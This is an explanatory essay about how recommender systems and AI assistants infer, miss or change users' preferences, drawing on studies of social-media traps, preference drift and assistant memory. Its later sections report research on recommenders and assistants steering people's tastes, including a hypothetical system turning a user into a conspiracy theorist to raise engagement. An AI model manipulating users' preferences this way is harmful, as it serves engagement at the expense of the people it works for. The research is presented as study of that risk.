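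The method assumes that anything that affects both what people watch and how they rate it will leave traces across many films. The statistician Alexander D'Amour gives examples in which such data still don't determine the answer, though Wang and colleagues say those examples rest on different assumptions. Either way, the method needs some evidence to start from, and if the viewer had never found those two dramas, her own record would give no hint that she liked them.

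Another approach is to give more weight to the kinds of item that a service rarely shows. Suppose the music catalogue has 400 pop tracks and 600 folk tracks. The service has played the listener 80 pop tracks, of which she liked 56, and 20 folk tracks, of which she liked 4. It played one in five of the pop tracks and one in thirty of the folk tracks, so each pop track she liked counts as five and each folk track she liked counts as thirty. The estimate is that she would like 56 × 5 + 4 × 30 = 400 tracks, or 40% of the catalogue, compared with the 60% she liked among the tracks she heard.

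This assumes that the service didn't pick the tracks within each genre that she was most likely to enjoy. If it did, 40% is too high. The estimate is also unstable because it depends heavily on a few folk tracks. If she had liked six of them instead of four, the estimate would be 46%. Reweighting also can't correct for a kind of music that the service never plays. If 50 of the tracks are choral works and she has heard none of them, there are no choral ratings to reweight.

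Researchers often combine reweighting with prediction. Suppose a model predicts that the listener would like 70% of the pop tracks and 40% of the folk tracks, or 280 + 240 = 520 tracks in total. Among the 20 folk tracks she heard, it predicted eight likes, but she liked only four. Each of the four missing likes counts as thirty, so the combined method subtracts 120 and arrives at 400 again. If the predictions had been right, the correction would have averaged zero, even with the wrong weights. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because it gives the right answer on average if either the predictions or the weights are right.

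Both can be wrong. *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (Kweon and Yu, 2024) found that the models researchers used for the two tasks were poorly calibrated. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 tracks a 20% chance of exposure, the listener should have heard about 20 of them. Exposure probabilities that are far too low do the most damage, because they can make one rating count as hundreds.

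*PUID* sorts current methods for dealing with hidden factors into two groups, sensitivity analysis and data fusion. Sensitivity analysis calculates how much the answer would change if an assumption were wrong by a given amount. Suppose that, in each genre, the listener would like the unplayed tracks at least half as often as the played ones, and at most equally often. She would then like between 23% and 40% of the catalogue. This range is much more useful than 6% to 96%, but "at least half as often" is a judgement her record cannot confirm. Data fusion combines the ordinary record with another source, such as ratings of randomly chosen items.

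A service can collect such ratings through random exploration. Suppose it plays the listener 100 of the remaining 900 tracks, picked at random, and she likes 30. The best estimate is then that she likes 60 + 0.3 × 900 = 330 tracks, or 33%, with a margin of error from about 25% to 41%. This estimate doesn't depend on why the service played the first 100 tracks, because it picked the next 100 at random from the rest.

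To provide this information, the listener has heard 70 tracks she didn't like, compared with 40 in the first hundred. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* that random recommendations may make a service worse to use. Wang and colleagues describe random test data as expensive to collect, and name two available datasets that include it, one about music and one about shopping for coats.

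Random exploration is also better at estimating an average than at finding a rare taste. If the 900 unplayed tracks include five choral works that the listener would love, a random hundred has only a 45% chance of including at least one. Even if it does, one hearing may not be enough for a taste that takes time to form. A service with tens of millions of tracks can't try everything on everyone, so it has to guess what is worth trying, and that guess relies on the assumptions that random exploration was supposed to remove.

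Assistants have a similar problem. People can ask them for things that no menu offers, but only if they think to ask. Someone who assumes that an assistant can't help with a confusing letter from the tax office won't show it the letter. The assistant's memory will then contain no sign that she wanted help, and she won't find out that it was available.

### What nobody can choose alone

Some preferences would not show up in behavioural data even if every option were on the screen, because they are about what a whole group does. A music service might eventually play each listener the right track and still not detect these preferences.

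In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured one such preference among US college students, whom they recruited in the summer of 2023 through the survey company College Pulse. Their main TikTok sample had 371 users and 336 non-users, and a separate Instagram sample had 235 users and 25 non-users.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. Each student made a series of choices between keeping the account and giving it up for a particular sum. The researchers told them that a computer would generate an offer for one randomly selected student at each university, who would take part only if her earlier answers showed that she would accept it. Since her answers couldn't change the offer, exaggerating the sum she needed would only risk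 losing a deal she wanted.

Next, users said how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts if all the other participating students at their university had also received an offer to deactivate. Finally, they chose between deactivating every participating student's account, including their own, and leaving things as they were. If the accounts were deactivated, the other students would get just enough money to compensate them. Users who preferred deactivation were then asked how much money they would give up for it. Non-users answered only a version of this last part.

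These are the average values students put on four weeks of each app. A negative number means they would pay to switch it off.

| What the students valued | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Their own account, with everyone else still on the app | $55 | $47 |
| Their own account, after other students had received an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| The app on campus, according to users | −$24 | −$6 |
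| The app on campus, according to users and non-users | −$43 | −$9 |

About nine in ten users wanted to be paid to quit alone, yet 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred to have the app switched off for everyone, including themselves. Non-users of TikTok felt more strongly and would pay $65 on average to have it switched off. The $43 figure therefore depends on the mix of users and non-users among the students, since nearly half of the TikTok sample didn't use the app.

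The averages don't show how much students disagreed. Bursztyn and colleagues sorted the answers into $20 brackets, and the median TikTok user was in the bracket just below zero, while the median Instagram user was in the bracket just above zero. So the typical user was close to indifferent about a campus-wide break, and students with strong feelings had a large effect on the averages.

The students' answers are consistent, though they may look contradictory. Choices don't reveal a person's overall level of utility, which here determines whether she would prefer that nobody had TikTok. Suppose two students each value a campus without TikTok at $0. One is $55 better off using TikTok when everyone else does, and would be at $0 if she alone gave it up. The other is $24 worse off using it, but would be $79 worse off as the only person without it. Both would demand $55 to quit alone, and their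 records could look identical, but the second would prefer that TikTok disappeared for everyone. The averages for TikTok users imply the second student's numbers.

The researchers call the second student's situation a product market trap. She can't escape it by using the app less, because that moves her towards the outcome she likes least. An agreement to leave together might not hold either. Even after other students had received an offer to leave, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave. This may be partly because students have friends elsewhere. On average, participants estimated that 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students.

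The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the app why they still used it. Among Instagram users, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out, 21% entertainment and 11% addiction. TikTok users gave more varied reasons, with 40% mentioning a fear of missing out, 33% addiction and 31% entertainment. So some TikTok users may be like Kleinberg and colleagues' party guest, who can't stop eating chips, as well as being in a social trap. When the researchers asked these TikTok users how they would feel if they alone left, 35% expressed a fear of missing out, but 33% said they wouldn't mind much. Social pressure clearly explains part of why people stay, but probably not all of it.

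The results don't seem to come from a general dislike of technology or from the wording of the questions. In a nearly identical experiment on map apps, students put a positive value on keeping the apps on campus. Only 5% would prefer a world without map apps, compared with 57% of all respondents for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

### How far to trust the students' answers

The campus-wide shutdown never happened. It depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and College Pulse's panel included only 7% of undergraduates at the average college in the sample. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their wording may have come close to deception. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching the target at 45% on average. It is reassuring that those who thought it more likely didn't value the app's presence on campus any more highly, but nobody knows how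 these students would feel after a month without the app.

The answers also depend on which question people are asked. Although 60% of TikTok users preferred to switch it off on campus for four weeks, only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the difference went the other way, with 46% preferring the campus shutdown and 57% preferring a world without the app. A month's break with classmates differs from abolishing an app, so people can reasonably want one and not the other. But these gaps are a good reason not to treat any single percentage as the share of people in a trap.

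Study data, like ratings, can be missing for reasons related to people's preferences. Only 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Of those who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those in the final sample. Weighting the two groups by size gives roughly 47%, which is still a large share but ten points below the headline 57%.

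All the participants were college students, most of them women. The same researchers argue in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) that other groups probably experience similar effects of a different size. They also suggest that older adults may have less fear of missing out. Some of the team founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together, so they have a stake in the idea. If many people sign up, that would be some of the first behavioural evidence of the preference.

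### Evidence from groups that leave together

How people behave when they quit an app on their own is a poor guide to what they would do if everyone quit. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with real incentives about a proposed US ban on TikTok. People valued other social apps substantially more if all users were leaving TikTok than if only they were leaving. A company that studied only the people who quit would therefore misjudge what its users would want after a ban.

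In December 2025, Australia tried a collective exit by banning children under 16 from holding accounts on major social platforms. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 Australian teenagers in March and April 2026, and estimated in *Why Bans Fail* (2026) that only about a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying. On average, teenagers said they would comply only if about two-thirds of their peers did. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliance had fallen to about 5% two months later.

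Two girls may both log in to a platform every evening, even though one would leave if most of her class did and the other would never leave. Their records don't show this difference, which could determine whether a ban works. The teenagers in the survey preferred an app that would help them limit their own use over an outright ban, so the survey doesn't show that they want everyone to leave.

AI assistants can create similar pressure. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked 993 US parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a premium AI model for their child's education. Their answers could determine whether they got the subscription, worth $60, or cash. When the share of other teenagers in their state using AI rose from 20% to 80%, the average amount parents would pay rose by more than 60%.

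The researchers also told some of the parents about a field experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions did nearly 20% worse on a later test without it. This had almost no effect on what the parents would pay, but 57% of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools, compared with 44% of the other parents. In follow-up answers, about a fifth of the parents who wanted a ban but let their own child use AI said they worried about children falling behind. This was the most common type of reason, but it doesn't explain why most of those parents let their child use AI.

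A parent may pay for an AI assistant that their teenager uses for homework every night, yet wish no student had it. The company's subscription records would show strong demand, and the assistant might remember the teenager's nightly use, but neither would show the parent's preference.

### What people keep to themselves

Some people deliberately keep a preference out of the system's records. A man might ask his assistant about recipes in ordinary chats but ask about his debts in a temporary chat, which the assistant won't remember. A teenager who shares a video account with her brother might never click on videos about being gay, because he would see them in the history. Her record would look like that of someone who wasn't interested.

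The social media experiment gives a rough idea of how often privacy makes people hold back. To take part, users had to provide their account names and screenshots of their phones' usage statistics. Bursztyn and colleagues report that 43% of TikTok users refused and that 40% of those who refused mentioned privacy, which is about one in six of all the TikTok users they asked. The figures for Instagram were 54% and 32%, again about one in six. These people were refusing to give data to researchers, so they may be less guarded with an app they use every day. Wanting privacy also doesn't mean having a particular preference to hide.

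Data from similar users can help a service guess what a listener would think of a track she has never heard. It is much less useful for concealed preferences, because people with the same reason to hide something will often hide it too. If every teenager in the girl's position avoids the same videos, collaborative filtering will predict that she doesn't want to watch them.

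## What happens when preferences change without a signal?

People's records can become misleading even when they hide nothing, because their preferences can change while the old data stay the same. Suppose a woman truthfully tells her assistant that she wants blunt criticism of her short stories, but a year later she would rather have encouragement. Whether the assistant could know this depends on what happened during that year.

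She may have mentioned an event that makes the change likely. If she told the assistant that twenty publishers had turned down her first book, it could have guessed that she would now want something gentler, even though she never said so.

She may instead have started to behave differently, for example by ignoring the criticism and asking follow-up questions only about the praise. After enough of these conversations, the assistant could work out that something had changed, but until then it would keep giving her the wrong kind of feedback.

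Or she may still paste in her drafts and thank the assistant for its comments, but now dread reading them. Her record looks the same as that of a woman who still likes blunt criticism, so this is the only one of the three changes that no system could detect from the record, however good it was at learning.

Preferences sometimes change without any event that a person would think to mention. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how preferences shift as people use AI, lists stage of life, physical state and the passage of time as causes. A man who plans on Monday to study on Friday evening may prefer to go out when Friday comes, even though he has learned nothing new. Acting on a preference can also change it, most often when it was weak or uncertain to begin with. The system's own recommendations may change preferences too.

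### A change that left evidence

In 2018 Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post, posted about her pregnancy on Instagram. Her son Sohan was stillborn on 1 December, but she kept seeing advertisements for expectant mothers. Ten days later she posted an open letter to Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and the credit agency Experian, which GeekWire (2018) reproduced in full.

Brockell accepted that the companies had learned of her pregnancy from hashtags such as #babybump. But CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies* reports that she had also searched for "baby not moving" and asked why nobody had tracked that. According to BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*, she marked the advertisements as not relevant to show that she was no longer pregnant. The Daily Dot quotes her as saying that the algorithm "decides you've given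 birth, assumes a happy result" and sends advertisements for nursing bras.

Her change left plenty of evidence, although no single company necessarily had all of it. A company that saw only her pregnancy posts and then a request to stop pregnancy advertisements couldn't tell a stillbirth from a live birth. Live births are far more common, so guessing that she had a healthy baby would usually be right, but wrongly guessing this would do much more harm than wrongly guessing a stillbirth. The BBC's *The women taking Meta to task after their baby loss* describes British women with similar experiences, including Rhiannon Lawson from Suffolk.

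### How often events change what people want

Few events change what a person wants to see as completely as Brockell's loss did. In *HorizonBench* (2026), first released in April and revised in November, Li, Paranjape and colleagues measured how much preferences change around more ordinary events. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks and collected 83,024 ratings. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, and picked and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they said whether it had happened and rated the same six again.

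The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, and 17.5% of the events met this criterion. The share depends heavily on the three-point threshold, and would be 46% with two points and 7% with four.

In the events that counted, 2.6 of the six ratings moved by three points or more on average. So even a preference that someone expected an event to affect had only about an 8% chance of being part of such a change. An assistant that knew only that something had happened would usually do best to stick with the old preference. To do better, it would have to understand what the event meant to that person.

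These figures are rough. People don't answer surveys exactly the same way every fortnight, so some of the movement is probably noise. Ratings around events that people cancelled or postponed could have shown how much was noise, but the calculation leaves those events out. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The events were also planned, and a bereavement or losing a job might change more.

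### Can assistants infer the change?

Real conversations don't record exactly when a user's preferences change, so Li and colleagues simulated 360 users to test assistants. Their software gives each user a set of preferences, changes some of them after life events, and has a language model write six months of conversations with an assistant. The user mentions each event without stating the new preference, but often shows it in later conversations.

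One simulated user owns a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup, she asks the assistant for support and likes replies that tell stories. That autumn the restaurant has a fire, she wins a heritage award, and the software changes her preference to step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model being tested has to choose the best of five replies, all of which suit the occasion. One tells a story, as she used to like, one gives her a three-step plan, and the other three each use a different style.

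Li and colleagues tested 25 models on 4,245 such questions. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. All 25 did worse when a preference had changed than when it hadn't. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply more than 25% of the time, the rate expected if errors were spread evenly.

Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, mainly because of how the researchers selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five got it wrong, and only 9% passed. In those questions, the right reply tends to look wrong to anyone who doesn't know the user, so a model that picks the reply that sounds most suitable will do worse than chance. When the researchers required only three of the five models to be wrong, the best score rose to 74%.

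The evidence that models stick to old preferences is also weaker than it first appears. Average accuracy was 25.1% for changed preferences and 27.9% for unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty did not come from the change. Outdated replies made up 29% of the wrong answers, slightly above the 25% baseline. Most of that excess came from questions that OpenAI's o3 generated, where the share was 38%, compared with 26% and 25% for questions from the two other models. But in the version with the looser filter, outdated replies made up 54% of the wrong answers, so the strict filter may have hidden some of the effect.

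A smaller test gives clearer evidence. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and gave two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. This didn't help. GPT-6 Astra got 27% right and Gemini 4 Argon got 58%, compared with 28.5% and 63.5% when they had the full history. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. So both models could often use the new preference once the user stated it, but had failed to infer it from the event.

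As a check, the researchers replaced that sentence with one saying that, after the event, the user had finally cleared out her email inbox. This made no difference to GPT-6 Astra, but Gemini 4 Argon still gained about five points. Part of Gemini's 11-point gain may therefore have come from the reminder of the event, or from chance.

Three people answered 60 questions by reading what the user had said about the event and choosing her new preference from five possibilities. Their majority choice matched the intended answer 87% of the time. They had an easier task than the models, because the researchers showed them the right conversation and told them the old preference. On the 42 questions where all three people chose the intended answer, Gemini 4 Argon got 76% right with the full history, and GPT-6 Astra got 33%. At least one recent model can therefore make this kind of inference fairly well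 when the answer is clear to people.

The users in this test are invented, and a program determines when their preferences change. Changed preferences also make up 59% of the questions, while the human ratings suggest that any one event leaves most preferences roughly unchanged. An assistant that kept an old preference until it had good reason to drop it could therefore do badly on this test even if it worked well for real people.

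### Why better memory didn't fix it

Rereading months of conversation before every reply is slow and expensive, so many assistants search the history for passages that resemble the current request. Li and colleagues tested this by giving five models only the ten messages that best matched the question. All five did worse on changed preferences. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 52% to between 40% and 42%, depending on the search method, and it did no better with the ten most recent messages.

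A keyword search found the conversation about the relevant event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking messages at random would have found it for 22%. The search fails because a request for a confidence boost doesn't resemble a conversation about a fire.

Another approach is to store conclusions instead of conversations. Mem0, a widely used memory tool, extracts short facts as conversations arrive. With Mem0, GPT-4.1 answered 20% of the questions about changed preferences correctly, about the same as with the full history. Li and colleagues also prompted GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to take notes on the relevant conversations and record any changed preferences. Using those notes, the models got 21.5% and 42% right, worse than when they reread the conversations. A model won't record a change it doesn't detect, and its notes may leave out details that would have helped later.

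In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a broader range of outdated information. In one of their 400 scenarios, a user says she enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later mentions she broke her leg playing basketball. If she then asks for a commuting plan, the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55% of the questions right overall.

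That average combines three kinds of question. When a new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lived, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the old information as out of date 92% of the time if asked directly. It applied the new information to an ordinary request 71% of the time. When the question was worded as if the old information were still true, as in "since the user rides a bike every day", it corrected the mistake only 30% of the time. It did worse on all three when the change was indirect, as with the broken leg. False-premise questions are the least like normal use, since people usually know whether they still cycle to work. Without them, the model's average would be about 72%.

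Chao and colleagues also examined a memory tool called LightMem. When they asked about outdated information, it found the new evidence 78% of the time, so the main problem arose before the search, when the new information arrived. LightMem often found the old entry that the new information contradicted, but marked only 3% of those entries for updating. Both versions stayed in memory, and the old one usually matched the question better.

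Their own prototype, CUPMEM, checks old memories as soon as new information arrives. It marks each one as current, outdated or uncertain, and looks for others that the new information might affect. This raised the score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 9% to 68%. The model improved mostly at recognising outdated information and rejecting false premises. On ordinary requests, the prototype succeeded only 32% to 43% of the time. It also relies on a fixed list of the kinds of fact that can change.

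Deleting outdated memories can also be a mistake. The woman with the broken leg probably still loves cycling and will want to do it again when she recovers. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing outdated memories, therefore keeps them as a record of the past but stops them from guiding current decisions.

Dropping an old interest may be easier than inferring a new one. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants kept using short-term interests, such as planning a cruise, after they had expired. GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in 51% of its answers when it used Mem0, which searches stored memories, and in 26% when it wrote and revised its own summary of the user. A summary can leave out the cruise once the trip is over, but a search of stored memories for holiday ideas will still find it.

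Better memory tools also helped little in Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), where simulated users gain, drop and change preferences between tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. With reasoning off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 46% of the tasks when given the full history and 42% to 43% when using memory tools. Some weaker models did better with the tools, perhaps because the full history was too long for them to use well.

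Researchers still lack a test that follows real people and records when their preferences change. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closer with *AlpsBench*, which starts from 2,500 real conversations with AI models, but they used GPT-5.2 to write the new dialogues in which users' preferences changed. They too found that even the strongest models reached a limit when updating memories.

### How long a change takes to show

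If a user never mentions anything relevant, the system has to wait for her behaviour to change. How long it waits depends partly on how much weight it gives to the past. A simple rule is

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest observation

Each new observation leaves 90% of the weight on everything before it. After n observations following the change, what the system learned earlier still has a weight of 0.9ⁿ. That is 53% after six observations and 48% after seven, so the new preference takes seven observations to outweigh the old one.

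Seven interactions might take two minutes on a short-video app, but they would take seven months for a man who asks for a restaurant recommendation once a month and seven years for a family that books one holiday a year. By then, their preferences may have changed again.

The system could discount older behaviour faster. If each new observation reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 20%, the new preference would outweigh the old one after four interactions. But if a nephew borrowed the account and watched four cartoons, they would make up 59% of the estimate, compared with 34% under the slower rule. Adapting faster to real changes also makes the system more sensitive to accidental ones. Large platforms use more complicated rules, but they face the same trade-off.

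Ignoring old data doesn't solve the problem. A service that ignored everything more than a year old would stop relying on outdated tastes, but it would have less information about the family's holidays and wouldn't gain any about where they now want to go.

The calculation also assumes that the system gets the observations it needs. Suppose a film service shows a woman mostly thrillers, and she enjoys 55% of them. It once tried comedies, found that she liked only 20%, and stopped showing them. Her taste has since changed, and she would now enjoy 90% of comedies. She still enjoys 55% of the thrillers, so her responses give no sign of the change and the service keeps recommending the same films. Its estimate for comedies stays at 20% because it no longer shows her any.

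If one recommendation in twenty came at random from ten other genres, she would see a comedy about once in every 200 recommendations. Under the 90% rule, it would take seven comedies, and so about 1,400 recommendations, before their estimated appeal overtook that of thrillers. A service like this detects a fading interest sooner than a new one. If she had only grown tired of thrillers, the service would have detected the change much sooner, because it was showing her thrillers all the time.

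PersonaMem-v3 offers some evidence about how often behaviour reveals a change. Jiang and colleagues started with more than a million social media events, including likes, saves and skipped posts, and followed 200 users for 30 days. Of the 1,554 sustained interests they identified, 77% were "reinforced", meaning the user kept coming back to them, while 13% faded, 8% were emerging and 1% came in short bursts.

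About a fifth of the interests were growing or fading within a month. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 17.5% in the human study, which counts events rather than interests. Each PersonaMem-v3 user is also a composite. To protect privacy, the original dataset pooled the records of about ten people with similar interests and drew each user's events from the pool. A fading interest might therefore reflect the mix of people in the pool. The analysis also covers only sustained interests, so it probably misses many short-lived ones.

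Engagement with a topic can fade because the feed stops showing it, and it can continue after the person has stopped caring about the topic. The 77% is the share of interests for which engagement persisted. Some of the users who kept engaging may have wanted something else by the end of the month.

### Changes that leave no trace

A change in preference leaves no trace if the user's record would be equally likely without it. The change in the woman who now dreads blunt criticism leaves no trace as long as she behaves as she did before. If she stops pasting in her drafts, a system could eventually detect the change, though it might instead infer that she had given up writing.

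A preference can easily change without a signal when the user has given a standing instruction. Suppose a man told his assistant in 2025 to keep its answers short. He would now prefer more detail, but he has forgotten the instruction and assumes the assistant can only give short answers. He reads them and moves on, just as a satisfied user would. Because the assistant is following his instruction, it never gives him a long answer to react to. Unlike a planned trip, a preference for short answers has no end date that would prompt the assistant to update its memory.

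Nobody can estimate from behaviour alone how often preferences change without a signal. Comparing people's behaviour with regular reports of what they want would give a better idea. Li and colleagues' surveys recorded how people's ratings changed, but not what those people watched, bought or said to an assistant, so they can't show how many of the changes would have gone unnoticed.

People might be able to warn a system before their preferences change. Someone starting a demanding job in January could tell an assistant that she will probably want shorter answers by the spring. This would work only if people can predict their own preferences, and they may predict them poorly. In 2003 the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described projection bias, in which people expect their future tastes to resemble their current ones more than they will. If that is right, she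 would underestimate how much her preferences will change by the spring.

Li and colleagues asked their participants to predict their own ratings up to twelve weeks ahead, and to explain some of the predictions that missed by two points or more. They released the data and note that it could be used to test for projection bias, but don't report how accurate the predictions were.

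## What if the system changes the preferences it measures?

Some changes in what a person wants have outside causes, such as a divorce, but others are caused by the recommender. Suppose a video service predicts that a man might like true crime and puts it near the top of his feed. In January he watches three in ten of the true-crime videos he sees, and by June he watches eight in ten. The service may have become better at choosing videos that suit a taste he already had, or six months of exposure to true crime may have created that taste. The record of what he saw and clicked could be the same in both cases.

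### Two ways to predict well

A personalisation system can predict users better by finding patterns in their existing behaviour or by changing their behaviour to make it more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the first learning and the second steering in *Performative Prediction*, a review of research on predictions that affect what they predict. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the prediction fails. A prediction that someone will like a video tends to come true, because the service then displays the video prominently.

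They split a new model's error into two parts:

error after launch = error on people's current behaviour + change in error because the model alters their behaviour

Suppose a new model wrongly predicts 25% of the choices people make under the current recommender. After the new model launches, people behave differently, and it gets only 15% wrong. If nothing else changed in the meantime, the ten-point improvement comes from the model's effect on people's behaviour. This doesn't show that their tastes changed, because they may just click more predictably when the service puts its best guess at the top of the screen.

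Companies often retrain their models on new data, which can make steering harder to detect. If a feed full of true crime produces true-crime fans, the new data will make the feed look right. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. Another model might do better, but the data would not show it. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing people's behaviour and learning from it. In the worst case, an app's existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite.

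### How a feed can succeed without knowing its user

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a model in which people's tastes move towards things they like and away from things they dislike. The model represents a listener's taste as an arrow p and each song as an arrow q, all of length one. Her affinity for a song, written p·q, runs from −1 if the arrows point in opposite directions to 1 if they point the same way. After each song, her taste becomes

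new p = p + η × (p·q) × q, rescaled to length one

The number η measures how easily songs influence her.

Suppose a listener has an affinity of 0.98 for folk and 0.2 for jazz, η is 0.5, and the service keeps playing jazz. The first song raises her affinity for jazz to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which rescaling reduces to 0.29. It reaches 0.42 after the second song, 0.57 after the third and 0.996 after the tenth. By then her affinity for folk has fallen to 0.08. If she had started with a slight dislike of jazz (−0.2), the same ten songs would have taken her affinity for jazz to −0.996.

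The service does extremely well by the usual standard, her affinity for whatever it plays. The songs' shortfalls from a perfect 1 add up to about 3.1, however long she keeps listening. A service with better information about her that started with a song she rated 0.9 would have a total shortfall of about 0.2. Over 1,000 songs, her average affinity would be 0.997 with the first service and 0.9998 with the second.

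So the service needs to learn only whether she likes jazz at all. It can do this by playing one song for a while and switching to a very different one if her ratings are negative. Dean and Morgenstern prove that this works even with noisy ratings. In the example, the service gets nearly perfect ratings without ever learning that she was a folk fan.

If the service played her the same song every time, rising ratings would suggest that her taste was changing. But real services play different songs, so her ratings could also rise because the service was gradually finding the jazz she already liked.

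Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider another goal, leaving people's tastes where they started. Playing the song closest to a listener's taste doesn't achieve this, because her taste drifts towards the song. A random mix of songs on different sides of her taste can keep it roughly in place, if the catalogue is varied enough and each song influences her less than the one before. But this requires knowing her original taste, and recovering that from her ratings requires knowing how much each song has already changed it.

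Real listeners may not follow this rule. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people get bored with very similar recommendations, which would push their tastes the other way.

### Comparing people with how they would have been

To say that a feed changed someone's tastes, we need to estimate how those tastes would have developed without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a feed of random recommendations as the baseline. They train a model to predict how tastes respond to recommendations, using data on what past users saw and chose. They then simulate the same users with different recommenders.

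The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They scored each recommender's choices by the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed with the random feed.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
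| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column corresponds to a company's engagement figures, and the second recommender scores best on it. By the other two measures, that recommender gave people things they would rather not have had.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting people's preferences, so these results don't show how often real feeds shift them. Their method also assumes that the company knows how preferences lead to choices. Even in the simulation, estimates from behaviour could be badly wrong. Judged by random-feed preferences, the recommender that maximised long-term engagement had an estimated score of 2.05, but its true score was −1.09. The estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one.

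### Which self should count?

Even a perfect estimate of the shift in preferences wouldn't show whether it was bad. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order her a burger. It isn't obvious whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one.

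In another example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Each showing is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by the preferences he develops after the first one. Suppose showing him nothing is worth zero. Ten showings are then worth

- −1,000 by his original preferences
- +1,000 by his final preferences
- +800 by the preferences he has at each moment, since only the first showing bothers him.

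Carroll and colleagues argue that standard recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement come closest to the third measure, so they have an incentive to convert Bob. But we can't conclude from the numbers that this is wrong. If the content were opera, the same numbers would fit a man who hated his first opera and has loved opera ever since, and many people would say that the system had done him a favour.

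Relying on a user's original preferences can also go wrong. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows a different problem. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one, he would hate it. An assistant that followed his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

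The researchers compare eight possible goals and find problems with all of them. The most cautious goal lets the system influence someone only if no future version of that person would prefer that it had done nothing. This protects Bob from conspiracy theories, but it would also stop the system from introducing him to opera.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) addresses the risk of holding people to their old preferences. In its model, an assistant slowly updates its picture of a user's values, while its advice pulls the user back towards that picture. Suppose a woman's circumstances change, and each month she moves 10% of the remaining way towards values that would suit her new life better. After ten months, she has gone 65% of the way. But if each month her assistant also pulls her 30% of the way back towards its picture of her, and updates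 the picture by only 5% of the difference, she has gone only 29% of the way after ten months.

The result depends on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values, and nobody knows how strong that pull is. But it shows how an assistant could make its outdated memory look accurate.

Tomašev and colleagues also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes giving some weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. In Bob's case, his original and final preferences would cancel out if they had equal weight, so the answer would depend entirely on how someone chose the weights.

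### Changes people want

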